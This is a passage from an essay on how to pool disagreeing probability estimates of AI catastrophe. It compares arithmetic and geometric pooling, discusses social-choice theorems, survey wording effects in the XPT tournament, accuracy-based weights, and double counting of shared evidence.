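In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) groups Nash bargaining with several other methods that maximise a geometric average or, equivalently, the average of a logarithm. These methods tend to protect minorities because the logarithm of a gain falls without limit as the gain approaches zero. A large benefit to one party therefore rarely makes up for leaving another with almost nothing.

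In *The Least Controversial Application of Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant applies the idea to beliefs and claims that it gives proportional representation and resists gerrymandering. Suppose you think three outcomes have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. If you chose new probabilities to maximise the arithmetic average of what you assign to the true outcome, you would put 100% on the first. If someone then split the first outcome into two versions of 20% each, you would put 100% on the second instead. Maximising the geometric average would leave the probabilities at 40%, 35% and 25%, and the split would not change the first outcome's total.

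It is tempting to conclude that people who disagree should use the geometric pool, but Garrabrant's own formula for combining beliefs gives a different answer. Imagine drawing one hypothesis at random according to your confidence in each, then drawing an outcome according to that hypothesis. The formula chooses the probabilities that maximise the geometric average of what you assign to the outcome drawn. For a yes/no question, if P is the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities, it picks the q that maximises

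P ln q + (1 − P) ln(1 − q)

This is largest when q equals P, so the result is the arithmetic pool. One commenter on the post at first mistook the formula for the geometric pool, then noticed the error. The formula differs from ordinary averaging only in the more unusual case where some hypotheses don't assign separate probabilities to some of the outcomes. Garrabrant found this case more interesting.

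Another reason to favour the arithmetic pool here is that it resists gerrymandering. As in the example of the monster under the bed, dividing the same possibilities differently can change the geometric pool but not the arithmetic one.

Another commenter wondered whether the geometric pool might come from a bargain between hypotheses, in which each one's utility for an outcome is the probability it assigns to that outcome. This doesn't work in the simplest case. If hypotheses of 90% and 1% bargain over a probability q, with zero as the result of no deal, Nash bargaining maximises

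(0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)) × (0.01q + 0.99(1 − q))

The best q is about 44%, far from the geometric pool of 23.2%. The set-up is also a strange model of people, because someone who gives extinction a 90% chance usually wants it less than other people do.

### The near-veto of a confident sceptic

The geometric pool protects the people who are most confident, whether or not they are in a minority. Suppose nine members of a committee give a catastrophe a 10% chance and the tenth gives it one in a billion. The arithmetic pool is 9%. The geometric pool is 1.7%, so the one sceptic lowers the committee's estimate by more than four-fifths. If the sceptic had answered exactly zero, the geometric pool would also be zero.

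This has some merit, because the sceptic would have to live under burdensome rules that they consider almost certainly pointless, and nobody has shown that the sceptic is wrong. A group that wants every member to accept its decisions may be willing to give strong objections more weight than mild concerns.

But the same rule can leave an alarmed minority with almost no influence, as happens to the one person at 90% in the earlier example, where the other nine are at 0.0001%. To have as much influence on the geometric pool as someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, an alarmed member would have to put the chance of survival at one in a billion. Even Yampolskiy, at 99.9%, leaves a one in a thousand chance of survival. The formula treats both directions alike, but sceptics about AI catastrophe give far more extreme numbers than people who expect it, so in practice it is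 mostly sceptics who have a veto.

The veto also rewards exaggeration. A committee member who wants to block a programme can report one in a billion instead of 0.1%, and no outcome will show that they were lying. Exaggeration works under the arithmetic pool too, but mainly upward. In a group of ten, one member who claims to be certain of catastrophe can guarantee a pool of at least 10%. A group that doubts its members' honesty might do better with the median, which one member can't move far unless the group is evenly split.

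### Fair representation

Dietrich and List also ask whether a pooled probability should be justified procedurally or epistemically. On procedural grounds, it should represent the members' opinions fairly, which may mean equal weights even if some members know much more than others. On epistemic grounds, it should reflect the evidence or track the truth, so the better-informed members should count for more. They conclude that the arithmetic pool can be justified on procedural grounds but not on epistemic ones. They think epistemic arguments support the geometric pool if the members share all their information, and the multiplicative pool if their information is private.

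Their procedural case for the arithmetic pool starts from the democratic idea that the group's opinion on an issue should depend only on the members' opinions on that issue. If the group must also adopt any set of opinions that all its members share, and there are more than two possible outcomes, only weighted arithmetic averages meet both conditions. This prevents anyone from manipulating the result through the agenda. The organiser of a survey can't change the pooled probability of extinction by adding a question about smaller catastrophes, as long as nobody changes their own answers.

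However, the arithmetic pool with fixed weights allows another kind of manipulation. Dietrich and List warn that someone could change the group's opinion by choosing when to reveal information. In the earlier example of two people at 90% and 1%, an official could make the pooled probability either 49.7% or 71.5% by timing the news. The geometric pool doesn't depend on the timing, so the arithmetic pool is not fairer in every respect.

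Their claim that the arithmetic pool has no epistemic justification seems too strong. If one of the estimates is right and nobody knows which, the law of total probability requires the arithmetic pool. Their objection applies to groups that keep the weights fixed as evidence comes in, and a group can avoid it by updating its weights.

### When values differ as well

People who disagree about AI often want different things too. A group could then try to pool its members' probabilities and values separately, and choose whatever has the highest expected value. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that this can't work in general. They assumed four things:

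- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs.
- Its values depend only on its members' values.
- If the members agree on their beliefs, the group adopts those beliefs.
- The group never chooses an option when everyone prefers another.

The only way to meet all four conditions is to copy one member's beliefs and ignore everyone else's.

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows the difficulty by putting numbers on a story about a duel. Two gentlemen must decide whether to fight. Each would most like to win and is confident that he would. The first is afraid of dying and the second isn't. Not fighting is worth zero to both.

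| | Value if the first wins | Value if the second wins | Chance that the first wins | Expected value of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 1 | −5 | 85% | 0.10 |
| Second gentleman | 0 | 1 | 15% | 0.85 |
| Average values, arithmetic pool | 0.5 | −2 | 50% | −0.75 |
| Average values, geometric pool | 0.5 | −2 | 50% | −0.74 |

Both men want to fight, but a group that averages their values and pools their beliefs, either arithmetically or geometrically, would choose not to. This violates the fourth condition, but it may be sensible, since the men agree only because each expects to kill the other, and at least one of them must be wrong.

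The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), he objects to the rule that society must follow a preference everyone shares, because the rule ignores whether people also share their reasons. Dietrich gives the example of citizens who all vote to leave a union of states. Some want their country to be open to the world and the rest want it isolated, but each group thinks independence will bring what it wants.

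Spurious unanimity could easily arise in AI policy. Two ministers might both support a large state-funded AI laboratory, one because he thinks advanced AI is safe and wants faster growth, and the other because she thinks it is dangerous and wants the government to control it. Their agreement would be fragile. They would want opposite things once the laboratory had to choose between speed and caution, and a report that changed either minister's mind about the risk could end the agreement.

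If groups may ignore spurious unanimity, Hylland and Zeckhauser's result no longer rules out every reasonable compromise. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed in 2004 that a restricted unanimity condition leads to weighted arithmetic averages of both values and beliefs. On Dietrich's account, their condition applies only when the options' results depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability.

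Dietrich thinks this still leaves some spurious agreement. Acme's first bet seems to be an example. Both blocs wanted to bet that exactly one factory would succeed, but one bloc mainly expected it to be the anvil factory and the other the balloon factory. If their agreement was only a coincidence between conflicting views, it is easier to defend turning down the bet, which had looked like a drawback of geometric pooling.

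Dietrich therefore requires the group to respect unanimity only when its members agree about all the probabilities. He also requires it to update by Bayes' rule and to change its views only slightly when its members' views change slightly. The only rules that satisfy these conditions average values arithmetically and beliefs geometrically. In the duel, suppose everyone learns that the second gentleman doesn't have a superior weapon, which rules out one way he might win. If beliefs are pooled arithmetically, the group still refuses the duel when the men update before pooling, but accepts it when they pool first and the group then updates. If beliefs are pooled geometrically, the group narrowly accepts in either order.

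This is probably the best argument for the geometric pool as a compromise, but the theorem fails when there are only two possible states, such as extinction or no extinction. In Dietrich's framework, learning something means ruling out states, and ruling out one of two leaves the group certain, so the arithmetic pool cannot update wrongly. The argument therefore gives no reason to use the geometric pool when two groups each offer only a probability of extinction. It becomes relevant when a group has to plan for a series of events, such as AGI arriving and early systems behaving well, and wants to keep the same weights throughout.

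There is a simpler argument for the arithmetic pool when a group shares values and is making one decision, because the pool follows directly from adding up the members' expected values. Unanimity doesn't favour either pool in that case. If everyone prefers one policy to another and the result depends only on whether there is a catastrophe, any probability between the lowest and highest estimates leads to the same choice.

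### Keeping two numbers

A forecaster who joins a compromise should state their own estimate and the compromise separately. For example, a committee member could say, "My own estimate is 20%. The committee is acting on 5%, the average of its members' estimates, and I have agreed to that." Others can use the 5% to predict how the committee will behave. It adds no evidence to the members' estimates, so the committee shouldn't present it as a new expert opinion.

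When people report only their compromise estimates, others can end up counting some opinions more than once. Suppose Adam gives a catastrophe an 80% chance, and Beatrice and Charlie each privately give it 40%. The average is 53%. If Beatrice first averages her estimate with Adam's and announces 60%, someone who averages the three announced estimates gets 60%, because Adam's opinion now has one and a half times its original weight and Beatrice's has half. Scott Alexander had this problem in mind when he considered acting on the experts' view of AI risk while keeping his own estimate unchanged.

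Tomasik describes a related problem. Alice thinks the world has about 180 countries and Bob thinks it has about 210. If both move to the middle, they reach 195, the number of independent states that the US State Department recognises. But if Bob moves to 195 and Alice stays at 180, a team that averages their stated beliefs gets 187.5, which is further from the truth than if neither had moved. Tomasik concludes that Bob should keep his original estimate for as long as Alice does.

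The same thing would happen if the XPT's superforecasters adopted the arithmetic pool of 1.69% as their public forecast while the experts stayed at 3%. Anyone who then averaged the two forecasts would get 2.3%. Publishing one's own estimate alongside the compromise avoids this, because Bob can keep 210 as his stated estimate and still agree to plan for 195.

### If deferring is the accurate thing to do

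Defenders of epistemic modesty would deny that you should believe your private estimate. In its strong form, modesty means giving your own judgement no more weight than that of anyone else equally likely to be right. On this view, the pooled number is both a compromise and the most accurate belief available to you.

The main argument for compromise is symmetry. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about one. Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knows only this has no reason to favour either of them and would say about 60%. Adam has no better reason to favour himself, because his observations have already influenced his 80%. If he gives that number extra weight because he finds the observations convincing, he counts them twice.

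Larger groups seem to strengthen the case. If a hundred people make independent errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, their average will typically be about ten times as accurate as one person's guess. Tomasik, who finds the argument for modesty compelling, adds that our starting assumptions depend partly on our genes and upbringing. If we had grown up in someone else's place, we would have had their assumptions, which should make us less attached to our own.

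These arguments are much weaker for AI catastrophe than for trees. The errors of a hundred superforecasters are not independent if they share a model of how AI will develop. People who disagree about AI also tend to disagree about whether the two groups are equally likely to be right, since one has the forecasting record and the other knows the technology. And modesty doesn't determine which average to use. The choice makes little difference for 80% and 40%, where the arithmetic pool is the outsider's 60% and the geometric pool is 62%, but for 90% and 1% the arithmetic pool is 45.5% and the geometric pool is about 23%.

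Another objection to strong modesty is that most people who have thought carefully about disagreement reject it, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. Its defenders can exempt modesty from its own rule, though this is awkward, and they point out that many theories of rational belief run into trouble when applied to themselves.

A more practical worry is that if everyone deferred to the consensus, nobody would look for its mistakes. Tomasik thinks a community with varied beliefs may learn faster than a uniform one, and would like people to argue for ideas they want others to explore, even if they think those ideas are probably wrong. Defenders of modesty respond similarly, by suggesting that people track both the estimate they would reach on their own and the one they believe after taking everyone else into account. They suggest usually publishing the first, because it is more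 useful to others who want to pool. A modest forecaster and one who is only compromising would therefore both report their own estimate, but the modest forecaster would believe the one adjusted for other people's views.

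## Which groups count, and for how much

Anyone averaging estimates must first decide whose to include and how much weight to give each. If three communities that have studied AI put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, 5% and 0.5%, and each gets one vote, their arithmetic pool is 18.5% and their geometric pool is 6.0%. If the first community then splits over funding into two organisations that both still say 50%, and each gets a vote, the pools rise to 26.4% and 11.3% without any new evidence about AI.

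| How the votes are shared out | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per community | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| The same, after the alarmed community splits in two | 26.4% | 11.3% |
| The same, after the sceptical community splits in two | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| One vote per person (100 alarmed, 300 worried, 600 sceptical) | 6.8% | 1.7% |
| Votes in proportion to skill, if the worried community has shown twice as much as each of the others | 15.1% | 5.8% |

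If each community gets one vote, switching from the arithmetic to the geometric pool divides the estimate by three. Changing how the votes are distributed changes the arithmetic pool by a factor of up to four and the geometric pool by a factor of nearly seven.

The split would have made no difference if the two new organisations had shared the old community's vote. But this fix requires knowing which groups to count as one, and real groups overlap. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and whose members often worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Someone who gave one vote to AI experts and another to effective altruists would count some people twice. Forecasts also vary widely within groups. Among the superforecasters, the highest probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about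 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

Giving each person a vote removes the advantage of splitting a group but makes the result depend on how many people each side has. The XPT's medians for extinction by 2100 came from 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. If every participant held their group's median, one vote each would give an arithmetic pool of 1.03%, slightly below the geometric pool of 1.07% from one vote per group. The organisers could have raised the arithmetic pool by recruiting more experts.

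For epistemic pooling, the number of people who hold a model matters only if it is evidence that the model is right. A hundred people are better evidence for a model than one person if each worked it out themselves, but not if they joined a community because they already believed it. It therefore makes more sense to give each model one vote, adjusted for how well it has predicted events, than to give each believer one. For social pooling, one vote per person is a natural starting point because everyone has a stake in the outcome, however good their forecasts are.

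### What the public thinks depends on how you ask

If every person's forecast counted equally, the public would determine the pooled result almost alone. In a survey that accompanied the XPT, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told 80,000 Hours that he at first wondered whether the researchers had learned anything by asking the specialists.

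The researchers later asked the same people the question again in a different form. They first listed about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Event by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X", with examples |
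|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The public's second answer for AI is 600,000 times lower than its first. If we add the public to the XPT's two groups with equal weight, the new wording lowers the arithmetic pool from 1.79% to 1.13% and the geometric pool from 1.32% to 0.016%. The wording of one group's question therefore matters far more than the choice between the two formulas.

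The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which caused the fall. There is some reason to suspect the format. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible but very unlikely might therefore be comfortable answering 2%, but find 1 in 50 alarming and answer 1 in X with a much larger X. However, that research is about how people react to numbers they read, and the survey asked people to produce numbers.

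A follow-up also suggests that the examples affected the answers. When the researchers removed the rarest examples, several respondents again chose the lowest probability on the list. Psychologists call this anchoring, meaning that an answer stays close to a number the person has just seen. Karger thought these respondents might be badly calibrated, or might simply mean that the risk was very low. One reader suggested separating the causes with two surveys, one with the same rare examples written as percentages and one with "1 in X" and only common examples, such as a die landing on five.

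The lower answers aren't necessarily worse. In the interview, Karger asked the host for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. Hearing the figure for lightning led her to raise her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Percentages can also mislead people who know a subject well. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI but put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

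Surveys that don't ask for numerical probabilities don't give a stable picture of public opinion either. In a 2023 YouGov poll that set no time limit, 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause the end of the human race. In another survey that year, 66% said extinction from AI within ten years was "not at all likely". These answers are compatible because the periods differ, but neither gives a probability that can be pooled.

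### Were the experts anchored too?

Experts' answers also depend on the form of the question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asked some questions in two forms. One asked for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. The other asked for the probability that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. A consistent forecaster's answers to both would fit the same probability curve, but the researchers' answers differed between the forms on every forecasting question. The paper averaged the two.

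One critic of the XPT thinks the tournament's background material anchored its experts. The material on AI listed seven earlier estimates from forecasters and surveys: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Four of the seven were 5%, and the experts' final median was 3%. The critic suspects that experts were reluctant to move far from these estimates, while superforecasters resisted them better and noticed that most came from one community.

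Anchoring could also have kept some forecasts down. A participant who gave AI extinction a 22% chance during the tournament thought many others saw Toby Ord's 10% as the highest respectable estimate and didn't want to exceed it. The experts' median fell from 6% in their private forecasts at the start to 3% by the end. So if the list moved them towards 5%, something else lowered their forecasts further.

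An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, expected the format to matter less for the tournament's participants than for the public, because many experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. The critic agreed but replied that the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller effect on the participants would matter. If the "1 in X" question lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of only a thousand, the median would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

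As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the alternative question on experts or superforecasters, so the charge of anchoring is plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it by giving half of a new expert panel the list of earlier estimates and the other half no list. They could also test each format on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. Karger said early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers.

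### Does the average person know best?

In *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, the cryptographer Hal Finney gives an epistemic reason for including everyone. He thinks humanity's average opinion is a better guide to the truth on most issues than his own judgement. He argues that people should start from the majority view and depart from it only for very good reasons, because nearly everyone overestimates their own judgement.

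He asks readers to picture people's opinions as a bell curve, with the truth somewhere off-centre. People do better by keeping their own opinion only if it is closer to the truth than the centre is, and this is always the case for less than half of them. For example, about 34% of people are closer if the centre is off by half a standard deviation, and about 19% are if it is off by a quarter.

Opinions about AI catastrophe are skewed. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean answer was 16.2% and the median was 5%. If the right answer were 5%, everyone who said less than 16.2% would be closer to it than the mean, and that is more than half of the respondents. At most half can be closer to the truth than the median, because they must all be on the same side of the median as the truth. Finney's picture therefore supports the median in general, but the mean only when opinions are symmetrical. It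 also leaves open which scale to draw the curve on, and hence which average to use.

Finney acknowledges that his argument works best when people have many different biases that largely cancel out. That condition is doubtful for AI. Most people have had little reason to form a view on it, and their shared unfamiliarity, or a shared reaction to the word "extinction", would not cancel out. A minority that contradicts a firm and considered majority view should worry more than one that has an opinion on something most people ignore. A majoritarian would also have to know whether humanity's view is 2% or 1 in 30 million before deferring to it, and college graduates recruited online don't represent humanity well.

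In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise how researchers study existential risk and call for a more diverse field and more democratic policy recommendations. They argue that the dominant approach defines existential risk as the loss of a vast amount of future value, and that this definition depends on ethical assumptions most people don't share. In the 2024 version, they call it undemocratic for a field that speaks for humanity to rely on unrepresentative values, especially ones that suit elites who are adding to the risk.

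This argument is about values and decisions, and it gives little support to polling everyone on the probability of extinction. Cremer and Kemp themselves want to separate the ethics of extinction from the analysis of how it might happen. In the invented $10 trillion safety programme, a government could ask citizens how much they would pay to reduce the risk and ask skilled forecasters how large the risk is. If citizens valued preventing extinction twice as highly, the programme would become worthwhile at half the probability, but the forecasters' estimate of the risk would stay the same.

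Estimating probabilities can't be completely separated from making value judgements, because values affect which outcomes a survey counts as catastrophes and who counts as an expert. A critic could say that a small group of forecasters shouldn't be able to overrule the billions of people who will bear the consequences. That is a good reason to let the public choose the forecasters, question them and reject policies that rely on their forecasts, but being exposed to a risk doesn't make someone good at estimating it.

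In an online exchange about unrepresentative groups, one participant thought that a small group that disagrees with most of humanity should wonder why. Another replied that majorities have often been badly wrong, and that contradicting most experts on a subject is a stronger warning sign. The first participant then revised the advice to say that a small group should study how similar groups have gone wrong in the past. This version seems the most useful for AI forecasters, because they would be looking for a particular mistake, whereas including the public's estimate in the average would only change their forecast.

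### Weights earned by accuracy

The third option is to give more weight to people who have forecast well. The obvious evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, which scored the XPT's participants on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, which was not a statistically significant difference.

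The public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the middle of a field to its third percentile. On this evidence, a pool weighted by skill should count the public's forecasts very little. Language models' forecasts might merit more weight. On ForecastBench, a test that the institute runs for human and AI forecasters, the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd in the year to October 2025 as AI models overtook it, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. But counting each of those models separately would be a mistake, since they were trained on much of the same text.

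The participants' accuracy did not predict their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use their forecasting records to decide whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is more credible. Giving more weight to the most accurate participants would not systematically raise or lower the pooled probability.

The 38 questions may also be a poor test of the relevant skill. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued. A rule that predicts no change scores well on such questions, but it always predicts that humanity survives. The median of the participants' forecasts did about one standard deviation better than individuals, which is a good reason to pool forecasts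 even when we don't know whom to favour.

Choosing which questions should count towards the record is also difficult. On four questions about AI progress, the experts did much better than the superforecasters.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
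| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On climate technology, the superforecasters came closer than the experts. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, the experts expected $3.50, and it cost $7.50. When pooling forecasts about AI, it seems reasonable to give more weight to each group's record on the AI questions. *Long range subjective probability* offers some support for keeping a separate record for each subject. In forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders.

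The four AI outcomes are plainly related, because faster progress than people expected would cause all four. If we count them together as one typical result, they favour the experts by a factor of 2.8, raising the experts' weight from a half to 74% and the arithmetic pool for extinction from 1.69% to 2.3%. If we treated them as independent, the factor would be about 65, the experts' weight 98% and the pool 2.96%.

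Even that may favour the experts too much. Predictions of slow progress fail as soon as AI does something sooner than expected, while predictions of fast progress can't fail until their deadline passes, so people who predict fast progress tend to look better early on. Someone can also be right about how quickly AI will improve but wrong about how dangerous it will be.

### How the weights should change

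If one of the groups has the right model and we don't know which, Bayes' rule changes each group's weight in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. For example, the XPT asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If it happens, an expert weight of a half should rise to 90%, and the arithmetic pool for extinction should rise to 2.7%. If it doesn't happen, the experts' weight should fall only to 48%, because both groups thought this the likelier outcome. (Both calculations assume that neither group changes its estimate of extinction, though in practice each probably would.)

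A betting market can produce the same weights without anyone calculating them. Suppose the three imaginary communities start with $100 each and bet on whether AI will pass some test by 2030. The alarmed community gives this a 60% chance, the worried community 30% and the sceptical community 10%. Each divides all its money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to its probabilities, and the market pays out the whole $300 to the winning bets. The bets on "yes" are $60, $30 and $10, which total a third of the money, so the market's probability is 33%, the same as the arithmetic pool.

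| | Alarmed | Worried | Sceptical | Arithmetic pool for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money before the test | $100 | $100 | $100 | 18.5% |
| Money if AI passes | $180 | $90 | $30 | 31.6% |
| Money if AI fails | $60 | $105 | $135 | 12.0% |

The communities' shares of the money are now their Bayesian weights, so the richer community will have more influence on the price in the next round. Real markets only approximate this, because traders start with different amounts of money and rarely bet by this rule. In a market on catastrophe itself, people who correctly bet that it would happen could not be paid, because nobody would be left to pay them.

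In 2017, the mathematician Andrew Critch proved a related result for an AI system that serves two owners with different beliefs and goals. Suppose the owners want a plan that neither could improve in their own judgment without making it worse in the other's. The system must then give more weight over time to the goals of the owner whose beliefs better predict what it observes. If one owner gave an observation a 10% chance and the other gave it 1%, the first owner's weight relative to the second's should become ten times as large after the system makes that observation.

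This result is hard to reconcile with democratic equality. A community that forecasts badly loses its say over what happens to it, even though its members would die in a catastrophe like everyone else. People who know they forecast badly also have no reason to accept these terms. A group that wants to represent its members fairly may therefore prefer to update the weights on their probabilities but keep everyone's vote on goals equal.

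Bayesian weights limit how much a bad group can worsen the arithmetic pool's forecasts. With three groups and equal starting weights, the pool gives any sequence of outcomes at least a third of the probability that the best group gave it. The pool's total log loss can therefore exceed the best group's by at most ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, no matter how many questions there are or how bad the other groups' forecasts are.

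No such guarantee exists for the geometric pool, because one forecaster can cause it a very large loss. If a sceptic says one in a billion and a colleague says 50%, the geometric pool is about 1 in 32,000. If the event happens, the colleague loses 0.7 nats and the geometric pool loses 10.4, while the arithmetic pool of 25% loses only 1.4. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) shows that an opponent who controls both the forecasts and the outcomes can defeat any method of learning the weights. One absurdly confident forecast on the first question causes a loss too large for later good results to offset.

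They avoid this problem by requiring every forecaster to be calibrated, so that events to which someone gives 10% happen 10% of the time. Extreme forecasts are then rarely wrong. Their method starts with equal weights and, after each question, shifts them in the direction that would have reduced the pool's log loss. They compare the pool's total loss with that of the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight. Over T questions, the expected difference grows no faster than √T log T, so the difference per question shrinks towards zero. The result still holds with some miscalibration, provided nobody understates an outcome's probability by more than a fixed factor.

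That condition makes sense for an ensemble of AI models that developers have tested on thousands of examples. In forecasts of AI extinction, though, the other side disputes whether people who say one in a billion are well calibrated. A record on ordinary questions could show that a forecaster's 10% estimates are reliable, but checking estimates of one in a billion would take billions of resolved questions.

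### Counting the same evidence twice

A weight can also be wrong because one estimate repeats information already included in another. *A potential problem with group epistemics* gives the example of Alice, who investigates whether AGI will arrive within 20 years and becomes more confident that it will. Bob then reads mostly the same sources and reaches a similar view. He takes Alice's agreement as further evidence and becomes more confident still, although her view added nothing to what he had already read.

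The mistake can grow quickly. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie all start with a 1% probability of catastrophe, and the only evidence is one report that should triple the odds.

| | What they count | Announced probability |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | The report | 2.9% |
| Bob | The report and Alice's view | 8.3% |
| Charlie | The report, Alice's view and Bob's view | 45% |

Charlie multiplies the odds by 3 for the report, by 3 for Alice and by 9 for Bob, so he counts the same report four times. Pooling the three announced probabilities gives 18.8% arithmetically or 11.6% geometrically, but the correct probability is 2.9% because there was only one report.

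*A potential problem with group epistemics* also simulates people who each have some new evidence but treat everyone else's view as independent. The group becomes too confident and gives early evidence too much weight. If that evidence is misleading, the group takes much longer to correct itself.

Something similar may have happened in debates about AI risk, where a few early estimates are very well known. In the XPT, Karger saw an expert cite Ord's book to justify a forecast, and a superforecaster reply that this was only one philosopher's opinion. Another participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had put their own numbers into Carlsmith's chain of steps. If ten people take their estimate from Ord, a pool that includes Ord and all ten counts his estimate eleven times. Forecasters who start with Carlsmith's chain judge each step themselves, but if the chain leaves out a route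 to catastrophe, so do all their estimates.

People who rely on the same argument can still add something. If ten careful readers check an argument separately and find no mistake, that is better evidence than one reader's approval. How much they add depends on the correlation between their errors, which we can call ρ. If everyone's errors are equally large, the average of n people's estimates is about as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

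n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred people's forecasts are about as informative as nine independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are about as informative as two, and adding more people would never raise that number above two. A large survey of a community that shares its reading and assumptions can therefore be much less informative than its size suggests.

Deferring to others may be sensible for each person and still harm the group. One forum commenter simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow, in which each person combined their own observation with the crowd's current average. Individual guesses were most accurate when people gave the crowd about 78% of the weight, but the more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the cow's true weight. The simulation is unpublished and depends on its assumptions, but it supports asking forecasters for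 their private estimates as well as their final ones.

Published pools cause the same problem when someone pools them again. Suppose a website averages the alarmed community's 50% and the worried community's 5% and publishes 27.5%. A journalist then collects four estimates, one from each of the three communities and one from the website.

| What the journalist pools | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
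|---|---|---|
| The three communities | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| The three communities and the website | 20.8% | 9.1% |

The website has no evidence of its own, and including it raises both pools because its estimate repeats the views of the two more worried communities. The journalist should either leave it out or use it in place of those two estimates, with their combined weight. This replacement again gives 18.5% with arithmetic pooling, but it gives 8.2% with geometric pooling because the website's figure is already an average of probabilities rather than log-odds.
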